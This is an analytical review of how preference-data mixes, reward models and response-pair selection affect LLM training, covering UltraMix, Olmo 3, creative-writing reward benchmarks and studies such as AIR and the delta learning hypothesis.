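Djuhera and colleagues then built a dataset, UltraMix, from all five. They kept a pair only if its prompt was rated good or excellent and was not rated very easy, and if a separate reward model scored the preferred response above the rejected one. The last condition removed many pairs, because the reward model's scores matched only 70% to 80% of the labels in the four general datasets.

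Next they dropped pairs whose preferred response had a low score for its dataset. The cut-off was the 25th percentile for the general datasets and the 80th for Code-Preference-Pairs, so that code wouldn't make up too much of the mix. This step compares raw scores across prompts, but Bradley-Terry training doesn't make those scores comparable. The reward model tended to give higher scores to both responses when the prompt was harder, so the cut-off probably removed some good answers to easy questions.

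After the researchers removed duplicate prompts, 170,000 pairs remained. Information seeking made up 31% of them, compared with 38% of the Tulu 3 mix. Reasoning made up 6%, compared with 9%, and coding 22%, compared with 12%. Llama's average score was slightly higher with UltraMix-170k than with the Tulu 3 mix (54.16 against 53.96), but it did worse on code, on the harder mathematics benchmark and on following explicit instructions. Without TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, its average would have been slightly lower than with the Tulu 3 mix.

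The researchers concluded that their filter had removed too many useful examples, and they restored some in two steps:

| Dataset | What changed, according to the paper | Llama average | Qwen average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 mix | – | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| UltraMix-170k | Filtered by prompt quality, difficulty and reward | 54.16 | 60.48 |
| UltraMix-187k | 17,000 more pairs, mainly to help mathematics and code | 55.36 | 61.62 |
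| UltraMix-190k | 3,000 more pairs on information seeking and reasoning | 56.04 | 62.05 |

All eight models scored higher when trained on UltraMix-190k than on the Tulu 3 mix, by 1.1 to 2.5 points, even though UltraMix-190k has 30% fewer pairs. Training Llama on it took about 8 GPU hours in total across eight processors, compared with 11 for the Tulu 3 mix.

It is harder to tell which additions helped. The main text describes the 17,000 added pairs as mathematics and code, but the appendix describes them as high-scoring pairs from all five datasets. The task shares fit the appendix better because they imply that mathematics and code grew by about 7,000 pairs, and information seeking and reasoning by nearly 10,000.

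The final step raises a similar problem. Adding 3,000 pairs, less than 2% of the data, apparently improved Llama on 13 of the 14 benchmarks, which the paper attributes to instruction-following examples helping with other tasks. But that step also added about 12,000 pairs from the Tulu 3 mix and removed about 9,000 from UltraFeedback. Many prompts appear in both sources with different responses, so the researchers' deduplication may have kept different versions the second time. The datasets before and after this step therefore seem to differ by more than the 3,000 new pairs.

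### Share, count or quality?

A task might benefit from having a larger share of the data, more pairs in total or better pairs. Djuhera and colleagues suggest that the number of mathematics pairs may matter more than their share, because the Tulu 3 mix did better than ORPO on mathematics despite devoting a smaller share to it. Multiplying the shares by the size of each dataset gives a rough test, here with Llama's scores:

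| Preference data | Mathematics share | Mathematics pairs | MATH (competition problems) | GSM8K (school word problems) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | – | – | 12.08 | 76.19 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 0% | 0 | 15.11 | 76.35 |
| HelpSteer2 | 3.3% | 350 | 14.88 | 76.88 |
| UltraFeedback | 3.6% | 2,200 | 18.81 | 78.47 |
| ORPO | 28.9% | 12,800 | 20.39 | 81.96 |
| Tulu 3 mix | 16.7% | 45,600 | 22.66 | 79.48 |
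| UltraMix-190k | 19.0% | 36,100 | 23.56 | 82.48 |

Among the original datasets, the number of mathematics pairs roughly predicts MATH scores but not GSM8K scores, where ORPO beat the Tulu 3 mix with both Llama and Qwen. UltraMix-190k did best on both benchmarks with fewer mathematics pairs than the Tulu 3 mix. Returns also diminish quickly. UltraFeedback's 2,200 mathematics pairs produced nearly two thirds of the MATH gain that the Tulu 3 mix achieved with 20 times as many. More coding pairs don't always produce better coding scores either. UltraMix-170k had more coding pairs than the Tulu 3 mix, and they made up a larger share of its data, but it scored lower on HumanEval with both models.

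The evidence that quality matters is stronger. In one experiment, the researchers filtered each of the five original datasets by removing only the pairs that the reward model ranked in the opposite order from their labels. The average score rose for every dataset on both models. For the Tulu 3 mix on Llama, it rose from 53.96 to 54.94, so removing doubtful labels from a single dataset worked better than the full method used to build UltraMix-170k.

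"Quality" here means agreement with one reward model, which was trained on HH-RLHF, Reddit votes and UltraFeedback. Where HelpSteer2's human annotators disagreed with the reward model, the filter used the reward model's judgment. The filter may also have changed the task mix, if the reward model's preferences differ from the labels more often on some tasks than on others.

When the researchers combined all five datasets, filtering for quality alone didn't give the best results. Llama averaged 51.74 with only the reward-order filter, well below its score with the unfiltered Tulu 3 mix, and 53.29 with only the prompt-quality filter. Filtering by prompt quality and restoring tasks, without checking the reward order, gave 52.86. The full recipe reached 56.04, which the researchers take as evidence that the steps work best together. That is plausible, but none of these experiments changed a task's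 share while holding the number and quality of its pairs fixed.

The paper also doesn't report repeat runs or error bars. Ettinger and colleagues ran each of their evaluations three times on 14 models. The typical standard deviation was 0.2 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, 0.9 on IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys explicit constraints, and 1.5 on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Training adds more randomness. At an earlier stage of training, two runs of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model with different random seeds ended about 1.3 points apart on mathematics.

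By that standard, the 0.2-point difference between UltraMix-170k and the Tulu 3 mix on Llama could easily be chance. The advantage of UltraMix-190k is more convincing because it appears in all eight models. But each model trained on the same pairs, so the agreement shows that this dataset works well on these benchmarks, but not why.

### Which sources helped in 2024

An earlier comparison suggests that the source of the preferences matters as well as the tasks. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) tuned Tulu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2, on 14 datasets, counting two versions of UltraFeedback separately. They averaged the results over six areas, and the model scored 56.8 before preference tuning.

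UltraFeedback scored highest, at 61.0, when the researchers averaged its separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. Using its single overall rating gave 60.3. Dataset size mattered much less. An early version of HelpSteer with 9,270 pairs scored 58.0, while HH-RLHF with 158,530 pairs scored 58.1. Half a million pairs from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites with a great deal of programming content, reached only 57.8. They also lowered the coding score from 45.1 to 39.6, so having the right topic in the data doesn't guarantee that the labels reward the right skill.

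The best models improved by more than eight points on truthfulness and on instruction following, but no dataset changed factual knowledge scores by more than a point. Ivison and colleagues concluded that the public datasets of the time taught chat skills and style better than new facts.

They also tested whether a better reward model leads to a better policy. They trained reward models on UltraFeedback alone and on a mix of six datasets, then tuned a policy against each one with PPO, a common RLHF algorithm. RewardBench measures how often a reward model picks the better of two responses.

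| Reward model | RewardBench | Policy's score on school mathematics | Policy's overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion parameters, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 53.0 | 62.2 |
| 13 billion parameters, six datasets | 79.8 | 51.0 | 61.6 |
| 70 billion parameters, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
| 70 billion parameters, six datasets | 73.9 | 51.5 | 61.8 |

The wider mix raised the smaller reward model's accuracy by almost 19 points, but the policy got slightly worse. A larger reward model helped with mathematics and made little difference on other tasks. A developer who chooses a preference mix by testing reward models could therefore pick one that doesn't improve the policy.

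The policy is also trained on a mix of prompts during PPO, and these don't need labels. Ivison and colleagues added 20,000 mathematics prompts and 20,000 coding prompts to UltraFeedback's, then sampled the combined pool down to the original 60,908. Because the total stayed the same, this was a fairly direct test of changing the share of prompts from each task. The overall average fell slightly with all four reward models, and neither mathematics nor coding improved consistently. The researchers think UltraFeedback's prompts were already varied enough, so the change mostly reduced training on other tasks.

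Narrower targeting did work when mathematics was the only goal. Training with prompts from GSM8K's training set and a 70-billion-parameter reward model raised the policy's GSM8K score from 46% to 62%. The 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback gave worse results on any prompts outside UltraFeedback, perhaps because it couldn't score unfamiliar responses reliably.

These results come from a 2024 study of a model based on Llama 2, so the exact scores are a poor guide to current systems. The gap between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policy trained with it is still a good reason to test the policy directly.

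### What Olmo 3 adds

In one experiment at the SFT stage of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues started with 100,000 reasoning examples and added up to 100,000 more from one category at a time. Adding prompts with explicit constraints raised IFEval from 35.7 to 70.4 and MMLU from 52.4 to 64.1, but lowered HumanEval from 35.4 to 25.0. Adding ordinary chat doubled the score on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers, but also lowered HumanEval. Every category helped on at least one benchmark, so the team kept some of each. Because these tests added data without removing any, they don't separate the effect of a category's share of the mix from the effect of the number of examples. In two other tests, the team replaced the code examples in the starting set with code from a different source, and the average score fell from 39.2 to 34.5 in one and 36.9 in the other.

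The team also varied the mix in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and SFT, keeping each version at 100 billion tokens. Leaving out mathematics, code and reasoning examples cut the mathematics average from 57.3 to 27.5 and barely changed performance on general questions. Giving those subjects more weight and leaving out the question-answering and instruction data raised the mathematics average only to 60.8, and lowered the average on non-science multiple-choice questions from 77.4 to 69.6. Midtraining teaches a model to predict text, so the size of the trade-off may differ for preference pairs.

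The preference data for the reasoning version of Olmo 3 contain 200,000 prompts. About a third involve chat or precise instructions, 12% coding, 11% science and 10% mathematics. A fifth of the prompts come from WildChat. After DPO, the 32-billion-parameter model improved from 75.8 to 81.9 on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and from 66.2 to 70.7 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Its AlpacaEval score rose by almost ten points.

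But the IFEval score fell from 83.9 to 80.6, even though about 11% of the prompts asked the model to follow precise instructions. It also fell in the smaller, seven-billion-parameter version. A likely reason is that the labels favoured the larger of two Qwen models, whether or not its response met every constraint. Reinforcement learning, which checked the constraints directly, later raised the larger version's score to 89.0. A task's share of the prompts is therefore a poor guide to what a model will learn unless the preferred responses are better at that task.

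### What these benchmarks leave out

The 14 benchmarks behind UltraMix mostly check whether a model answers correctly, writes working programs and follows instructions in ways a program can verify. They don't test whether it gives kind or sensible advice, refuses a dangerous request or tells a writer the truth about a weak story. A dataset could change all these habits in a model without changing the dataset's place in the ranking.

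The 2024 comparison shows how much the choice of test areas can matter. Its six areas included safety. The 2023 data from LMArena raised the instruction-following score from 44.2 to 50.8 but cut the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3, as one might expect from voters who punish refusals. The model lost 2.1 points overall. Without the safety score, it would have gained 2.3 points and the data would have looked like a good choice.

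A higher TruthfulQA score can't show that a model has learned to value the truth, although this benchmark comes closest to measuring a value, since a model that repeats popular falsehoods could be called less honest. Training on Code-Preference-Pairs raised Llama's score by more than nine points, even though nothing in the code pairs rewards honesty about the world. Training on UltraFeedback, which took some of its prompts from TruthfulQA, raised the score by about three points.

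The 14 benchmarks provide no evidence about creative work. The Tulu 3 mix has about 26,700 pairs on creative writing and UltraMix-190k has about 16,700, but the scores would not show whether training on about 10,000 fewer pairs made the model a better or worse judge of a poem.

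## Do reward models trained on general data recognise good creative writing?

Creative writing makes up only about 5% to 10% of the pairs in the public datasets that Djuhera and colleagues sorted by task. A reward model trained on such data learns human preferences mostly from explanations, advice and code, and some of what it learns may be wrong for fiction.

Suppose someone writes that a lump on their dog's leg has doubled in size in a month and asks what to do. One response tells them to see a vet this week, and the other says only that the lump might or might not be serious. Nearly everyone would choose the clear instruction. Now suppose the prompt asks for the last lines of a story about a man waiting for his dog's test results. One response reads, "The vet called. The lump was harmless, and Tom learned not to worry so much." The other reads, "The phone rang. Tom let it ring and threw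 the ball again." Many readers would prefer the second ending, although it doesn't reveal whether the lump is serious, which is what the dog owner in the first example needed to know.

Pooling creative prompts with a larger number of other prompts can hide what annotators prefer in creative writing. If annotators prefer the open-ended response in 70% of creative pairs but only 20% of other pairs, and a tenth of the pairs are creative, a reward model with one coefficient for open-endedness would penalise it in stories too. Creative pairs would have to make up more than 60% of the data for the model to reward it. A larger model can treat fiction as an exception, but only if its training data includes enough fiction.

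Ying, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, wrote different standards for different genres to guide their annotators. The purpose of a functional document should be immediately clear. Fiction should show events through action and dialogue instead of just telling them. A comic piece may deliberately break the rules of logic.

### A test without obvious errors

Ying and colleagues built WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of responses, to test whether models can judge writing when neither response contains an obvious mistake. Two creative writing instructors outlined tasks in 51 categories, from fairy tales to product manuals, grouped into eight broad genres. Twenty language models wrote five responses to each prompt. An automatic filter removed about 15% of them for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the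 prompt.

Eleven trained annotators scored the responses from 0 to 3. A 3 meant the text was creative enough to publish, a 2 that it was competent but predictable, and a 1 that it was formulaic or flawed. The researchers kept a pair if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better response, the scores differed by at least one point, and there was no confounding factor such as a large difference in length.

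They then tested 14 language models as judges, without any special training, and seven reward models. Four of the reward models only compute a score, while the other three, from the RM-R1 series, write out their reasoning before choosing. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Reward model | Method | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | Score only | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Score only | 62.6% | 55.6% |
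| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Score only | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Score only | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Reasoning | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Reasoning | 81.8% | 73.3% |

The score-based models averaged 52.7% and the language-model judges 53.9%, compared with 81.8% for reward models that reason. On RewardBench, reward models achieve 95%. Ying and colleagues conclude that current training mainly teaches reward models to detect objective errors, and that judging subjective quality may require explicit reasoning.

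### How well do the headline figures hold up?

The 81.8% is the English score of a single model. The three reasoning models average about 65% across both languages, so the gap between them and the models that only compute a score is about 12 points rather than 29. Two reasoning models with seven billion parameters each show an even larger difference, 25 points in English. RM-Mistral, which only computes a score, did as well in English as the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. Its 62.6% on 1,200 pairs is far above what guessing could plausibly produce.

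The score-based group is an odd sample of general reward models. It includes AceMath, a reward model for mathematics, so that model's weakness on fiction is unsurprising. AceMath's published English results are also identical to Skywork-Gemma's in seven of the eight genres, which suggests a copying error.

The evidence for single genres is weaker still. The paper reports that models' accuracy ranges from 18.2% to 81.8% across genres, but both extremes are on Chinese poetry and come from different models. Scores there are mostly multiples of one eleventh, which implies about 11 pairs, of which AceMath got two right and Skywork-Gemma got nine. A model that guessed would get two or fewer right, or nine or more, about one time in 15. Ying and colleagues write that every category has at least 20 pairs in each language, but 51 categories would then need at least 1,020 Chinese pairs, and the dataset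 has only 600.

They don't publish a rate of agreement between annotators either. The two-out-of-three rule excludes few pairs, because at least two of three annotators will always agree unless someone gives both responses the same score. The required gap in scores excludes more. Preferred English responses averaged 2.9 and rejected ones 1.6. Still, if each annotator had a 70% chance of picking the response that most readers prefer, a majority of three would pick it only 78% of the time, so even a perfect judge of readers' tastes would score about 78%. Without an agreement rate, it is hard to say what a good score is.

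The responses are also less closely matched in length than the description suggests. Preferred English texts average 1,450 words and rejected ones 840. A few very long texts widen that gap, and the medians are closer, at about 960 and 790. The paper doesn't report how often the longer text is preferred, so part of the 81.8% could come from a preference for length.

### Do low scores mean that reward models only detect errors?

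Comparing WritingPreferenceBench with RewardBench can't establish this, because the benchmarks differ in prompts, tasks and labels as well as in whether the worse response contains a mistake. A direct test would be to put errors back into some of the rejected responses and check whether the same models then chose correctly.

The annotators' criteria go beyond taste to include grammar, logical consistency and whether a text meets the prompt's constraints. The typical rejected Chinese response scored 1, which the guidelines compare to a middle-school essay. Reward models that were good at finding faults should therefore have had some to find in these pairs.

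The language-model judges' low scores on English scripts look more like the result of a shared preference that conflicts with the annotators' than of noisy labels, though the sample is only 23 pairs. Random errors in the labels pull a model's accuracy towards 50%, not below it, yet 13 of the 14 judges scored below 50%, and three got only about four pairs right. RM-Mistral got 18 right.

General preference data could produce such a preference. The guidelines list a rigid template, with a subheading at the start of every paragraph, among the faults that earn a score of 1, whereas voters on LMArena reward headings, lists and bold text. A reward model that learned this from requests for information would favour formatting that these annotators penalised. Nobody has tested whether this explains the results, but it fits a score below 50% better than error detection does, since a model that only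 detected errors should not favour the duller of two correct texts.

Ying and colleagues tested existing models and trained none on creative writing, so their benchmark can't separate the effects of missing genre data from those of a poor choice of architecture. But their results cast doubt on reasoning as the remedy. Among the language-model judges, reasoning ability had almost no correlation with accuracy ($r = 0.08$), and o3 with high reasoning effort scored 48.1% in English.

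### Can a reward model change its standard when the prompt does?

A reward model might fail on fiction because it judges fiction poorly, or because it applies one standard to everything. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested whether reward models can switch standards. They had language models write four responses to each of a set of chat, writing, reasoning and safety prompts. The responses differed in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. For each set of responses, a model then wrote four new prompts, each of which made a different response the right one.

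In one example, four responses all explain armed robbery. A short, formal definition suits someone preparing legal documents, and a long, chatty explanation suits someone planning a safety workshop for teenagers. Both are accurate, but a reward model that always scores the fuller answer higher will be wrong for the person preparing legal documents.

The benchmark has 1,097 of these sets, 253 of them about writing. The best of 24 model configurations, a score-based Skywork model with eight billion parameters, ordered 70% of pairs correctly. No configuration picked the right response out of four more than 49.3% of the time, while random guessing would be right 25% of the time. General reward models can therefore adapt to a stated preference to some extent, but they often fail.

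In the writing sets, the Skywork model ordered 67.7% of pairs correctly, while the best general language model, which has 235 billion parameters, managed 65.6%. Zhou and Li also reworded each prompt twice without changing its meaning. The larger model ranked the four responses identically for all three versions in only 10% of writing cases, compared with 55% for the Skywork model. They suggest that long texts, which averaged about 1,450 tokens in this category, distract models that judge by generating text. This doesn't directly contradict the RM-R1 result, because *RMGAP* includes no reward models trained to reason.

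The test covers only style, so a model could do well by matching "formal and brief" to a formal, brief response, without recognising whether a story is moving. Language models wrote both the prompts and the responses, and the researchers checked a random 20% of the sets by hand.

### What does training on stories achieve?

Three teams have trained reward models on stories, each using a different source of judgments. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) used votes on Reddit. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) combined readers' behavior with many automatically constructed pairs. *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) used the judgments of professional screenwriters.

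| Study | Training pairs | Test (score for guessing) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fein and colleagues | 43,827 | 2,480 pairs (50%) | 58%, untrained Llama 8B judge | 78% |
| Xia and colleagues | 93,729 | 1,133 sets of four stories (25%) | 53.5%, untrained Qwen3-8B | 75.0% |
| Li and colleagues | Over 4,000 from screenwriters, plus synthetic pairs | 500 pairs (50%) | 63.1%, Qwen2.5-32B after SFT only | 68.3% |

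The Reddit stories come from a forum where users respond to writing prompts. Fein and colleagues kept a pair only if both stories had at least ten upvotes, the winner had clearly more upvotes, and the winner was posted later, so it hadn't had longer to collect votes. The longer story won 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until longer stories won no more often than shorter ones. These filters helped more than extra data did. A small reward model trained on 395,000 pairs without the timing rule levelled off at 65% accuracy, and one trained on 1.03 million pairs with the timing rule but no length correction levelled off at 70% and strongly favoured longer stories.

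Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best untrained judge, agreed with the votes 73% of the time, only five points less than the trained model. Votes are also an imperfect measure of literary quality. The researchers read 50 pairs and found that the winners often had a twist or a surprising joke, which fits Reddit users' known liking for humour. A reward model trained on these votes might undervalue a quiet story about grief.

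Xia and colleagues used four methods to build their training pairs:

- For about 6,000 pairs, they took two human stories of a similar kind from Douban, a Chinese website, and had GPT-4o write a premise that suited both. The story with more readers became the preferred one.
- For about 30,000, they preferred a human story to a language model's rewrite of it, which might change the ending or the emotional tone.
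- For about 10,000, two language models continued the same story, but only one could see how the human author had continued it. They preferred that model's version.
- For the rest, about half the total, language models wrote both stories. A larger model judged between them, or the larger model's own story counted as better than a smaller one's.

The researchers checked the assumptions behind the rewrites and the guided continuations on only 20 examples each. The rewrites helped most. Replacing them with an equal number of pairs from larger and smaller models cut accuracy from 75.0% to 69.9%, whereas replacing either of the smaller groups lowered it by one or two points.

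In an earlier version, they used the human author's continuation as the preferred response, and accuracy stayed below 30%. They suspect that the reward model learned to spot superficial differences between human and machine prose. But those differences must have been specific to the training texts. In 509 of the 1,133 test sets, the best story is the only human one, so a model that could reliably recognise human writing would have scored at least 45%.

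General reward models did badly on this test. Eight of them scored between 14.9% and 49.7%, and four scored below the 25% expected from guessing. They did worse when a human had written the best story, which suggests that they favour machine-written prose. An eight-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 31%. A version of the same model scored 41% on the writing part of *RMGAP*, where guessing also gives 25%. The model seems better at matching a style to a request than at finding the best story.

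The trained model may have acquired its own bias. The stories it picked had more very short and very long sentences than the correct ones. Xia and colleagues suggest that it may treat this feature of human writing as a sign of quality.

### Data, architecture or both?

Genre data clearly help, even for score-based models. A model trained with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss reached 78% on *LitBench*, matching the best model that generates its verdict, which shows that a model can learn literary preferences by scoring without reasoning. When Fein and colleagues trained models to imitate GPT-4.1's explanations before giving a verdict, accuracy fell to 72%.

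Li and colleagues found the reverse. Their pairs contain two continuations of a story, along with character profiles, the plot so far and an outline of what should happen next. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote an analysis of each pair, and the team kept the analysis only if its verdict matched the screenwriter's and stayed the same when the order of the stories was swapped. About 1,400 of more than 4,000 pairs met both conditions. The team trained a Qwen model to imitate these analyses, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for correct verdicts on the remaining pairs and on synthetic pairs for which several language models agreed on the winner.

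The largest model scored 63.1% with imitation alone, and reinforcement learning added five points. A Bradley-Terry model of the same size reached only 54.1%. The results may differ from those in *LitBench* because *LitBench* had about ten times as many human-labelled pairs, or because popularity may be easier to predict than a screenwriter's opinion. With 500 test pairs, the margin of error on each score is about four points, so the largest model's advantage over the Bradley-Terry model is reliable, but its 1.6-point advantage over the 14-billion-parameter version could be due to chance.

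Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, which the team used to label synthetic pairs, agreed with the screenwriters only 60% and 62% of the time. The trained model did better than either. Keeping only unanimous labels probably removed many of their mistakes, and the screenwriters' labels added information that the language models lacked.

### Do better reward models lead to better stories?

Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and asked crowdworkers to compare the stories that their reward model ranked best and worst. The crowdworkers chose the top-ranked story 57% of the time and the bottom-ranked one 41%. This preference is modest given how many stories the model ranked, and it suggests that much of the model's success with Reddit stories didn't carry over to machine-written ones.

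Xia and colleagues tested a new reward model by having it choose among 16 stories written by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for each of about 100 premises. Human annotators ranked all the stories, and in head-to-head comparisons the new reward model picked a worse story than its rivals less than 30% of the time. In both studies, the reward model chose from finished stories and didn't change how they were written.

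Li and colleagues also used their reward model to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning. On 300 new prompts, annotators preferred the trained model's stories 72.4% of the time and those of the same model before reinforcement learning 17.5% of the time, with the rest tied. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the trained model won 59.1% of the time and lost 25.4%, but this result doesn't isolate the effect of the reward model because the Qwen model had also trained on about 30 billion tokens of story-related text. A closer comparison changed only the reward model, and the version trained with the reasoning reward model beat the version trained with the Bradley-Terry one 62.7% of the time.

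None of the three teams reports how training on stories affected performance on general benchmarks. A reward model could get better at judging endings and worse at judging medical advice, much as the Llama model trained only on code pairs got worse at school science. A developer can avoid this problem by using a story reward model only for stories. Anyone who wants one reward model for every task would have to mix story pairs with general ones, and these studies didn't test how many story pairs that would take.

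## How does the choice of responses to compare change what is learned?

A model can learn different preferences from two datasets with identical prompts if the datasets pair different responses. Researchers have focused on three properties of a pair: how good both responses are, how much they differ in quality, and who wrote them.

### What one pair can teach

Suppose a tenant asks for a message to a landlord about a boiler that broke on Monday. A good response gives the date, says there is no hot water and asks for a repair by Thursday. A developer could pair it with a rambling, misspelled essay on how boilers work. Nearly every annotator would choose the message, so the label is reliable. But the responses differ in relevance, spelling, length, tone and much else, and a model can fit the label by learning any of these differences, most of which it has probably learned already.

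The developer could instead pair the message with a copy that differs only in setting no deadline. The label then depends only on the deadline, and the model learns from it to ask for a date. The label is also less reliable, because if 35% of annotators find the deadline pushy, a single annotator's label will favour the copy about a third of the time.

The margin between two responses doesn't show how good either one is. Two misspelled essays on boilers may have as large a margin between them as two good messages, but neither essay shows what a useful message looks like.

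Who wrote the responses matters because training changes what the policy itself tends to write. If the policy usually leaves out the deadline, the close pair corrects a mistake it makes, but making misspelled essays less likely will barely change the output of a policy that never writes them.

### Good responses, moderately far apart

In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied these properties one at a time. They began with the SFT version of the eight-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model and collected eight responses to each prompt, four from that model and four from other open models. A large language model rated each response from 0 to 9. For each experiment, they then ran ordinary DPO on 30,000 pairs.

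| Property of the pair | What worked best | Compared with | Average advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 2 or 3 | 1 | 1.29 |
| | | 4 or more | 5.42 |
| Score of the preferred response | 8 or 9 | 6 or less | 9.35 |
| Writers | One on-policy, one off-policy | Both off-policy | 1.38 |
| | | Both on-policy | 2.56 |

The team kept the distribution of margins the same when it varied quality or writers. It suggests that one-point differences are too noisy and that wide gaps make the comparison so easy that the model overfits. According to the paper's summary, both responses should score 8 or more, but the experiment applied that threshold only to the preferred one. With a margin of two or three, the rejected response would score between 5 and 7.

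A follow-up experiment kept half the responses on-policy but made them either all the preferred responses or all the rejected ones. When the policy wrote every preferred response, the average score on three benchmarks was 23.37, compared with 29.39 for the ordinary mix. When it wrote every rejected response, the average was 15.88, slightly below the starting model's 16.87 before any preference training.

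He and colleagues suspect that the policy learned superficial signs of who wrote each response. When the preferred responses all come from one source and the rejected ones from another, as with the large and small Qwen models used for *Olmo 3*, training rewards sounding like the preferred source. If the policy wrote all the rejected responses, training also makes its normal output less likely.

The researchers then combined their choices in a smaller experiment with 14,000 pairs. The average rose 5.31 points, from 40.37 with ordinary preference data to 45.68. The choice of response pairs contributed 2.46 points, of which 0.45 came from moderate margins, 1.36 from higher scores and 0.65 from mixing writers. Another 1.78 came from having the judge rate responses individually instead of in pairs, and 1.07 from choosing prompts on which different models' responses had similar scores. The researchers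 added these changes in a fixed order, so another order might have divided the gain differently.

Language models produced all the labels, as well as the verdicts on MT-Bench, WildBench and ArenaHard, three of the five benchmarks in the combined test. Those three account for about 85% of the total gain. According to the paper, the results held up with a different judge and different prompts, but the second judge was also a language model. A study with human raters might find a different best margin.

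A quality threshold can also change the task mix, as the filtering for UltraMix did. Prompts for which no response scores 8 drop out, and these prompts are likely to come from tasks that current models do badly.

### Wide margins or narrow ones?

In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue for wide margins between the two responses when the labels are noisy. Most preference datasets have one label per pair, and training treats that label as certain even if annotators would split 60–40.

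Let $p$ be the share of annotators who would agree with the label, and $\Delta$ the gap between the reward model's two scores. The loss calculated from one label differs from the loss that many labels would give by $(1-p)\Delta$. Lin and colleagues write the average squared difference as

$$\big[\operatorname{Var}(p) + (\mathbb{E}[p]-1)^2\big]\cdot \mathbb{E}[\Delta^2]$$

The first factor is small when agreement is high and similar across pairs, so they recommend keeping pairs with large, consistent reward gaps.

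The derivation splits the average into a product, which is valid only if the two squared quantities are uncorrelated, but in a Bradley-Terry model $p$ depends directly on $\Delta$. With $p=\sigma(\Delta)$, the squared difference for a single pair is zero when the gap is zero, peaks at a gap of about 1.3 and then falls, so by this measure the closest pairs aren't the worst ones.

The experiments are more convincing. The team trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, used it to measure the gap in every pair, and then trained new reward models on only the pairs with the largest gaps. It tuned policies against these new models and had GPT-4 compare the policies' responses with the preferred responses in the dataset.

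| Policy | Win rate with all pairs | Best win rate with a random subset | Best win rate with the largest gaps | Share of pairs kept by gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama-2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |

The filter also raised the win rate with DPO from 66.8% to 73.6%. The team tried several subset sizes and reported the best result, which probably exaggerates the gains a little. Performance tended to fall when the filter kept too few pairs, perhaps because those pairs covered a narrower range of preferences.

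The researchers had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs twelve times each to test whether small gaps indicate doubtful labels. GPT-4 agreed with the dataset's label 83% of the time on the fifth of pairs with the largest gaps, but less than half the time on the fifth with the smallest. Reward models trained on the pairs with the smallest gaps were less than 50% accurate.

In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) recommend those same close pairs. They measure the gap between two responses using the rewards implied by a DPO-trained model's probabilities, and keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps. On four datasets, this selection did better than five other methods. It also matched or beat training on the full dataset in over two thirds of cases.

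Their explanation is that close pairs influence training more, because DPO gives little weight to pairs that the policy already orders correctly by a wide margin. But that weight depends on the model in training, so a gap measured with another model can only suggest which pairs will stay difficult. A large update is also harmful if the label is wrong. Qi and colleagues rank gaps from lowest to highest, including negative ones, so their selection favours pairs that the measuring model ranks in the opposite order to the label. Some of these are hard cases, and others may be labelling mistakes.

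### Can weak responses improve a stronger model?

Bad responses can sometimes be useful teaching material, despite what the boiler example suggests. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) removed every UltraFeedback response that came from a model near or above the level of Llama 3.2 3B. Training Llama 3.1 8B to imitate the remaining preferred responses lowered its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. Training it with DPO on the same preferred responses, paired with the rejected ones, raised the average to 64.5.

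The researchers call the difference in quality between two responses the *delta*. They hypothesize that a model can learn the direction of improvement from the delta and go further in that direction than either response.

They tested this with a feature that is easy to count, the number of headings in bold type:

| Training for Llama 3.2 3B | Average headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
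| Imitate responses with three headings | 4.4 |
| Prefer three headings to two | 81.1 |
| Prefer two headings to three | 1.1 |
| Prefer one response with three headings to another with three | 6.1 |

The model trained to prefer three headings to two turned almost every word into a heading. The pairs compared only two headings with three, so they contained no evidence that 81 headings were too many. The same could happen with a trait such as reassurance, if the preferred response is always a little more reassuring and the dataset has no examples of too much reassurance.

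The effects on general quality were much smaller. When the team trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own responses to those of Llama 3.2 3B, its average rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Reversing the labels lowered it to 63.2.

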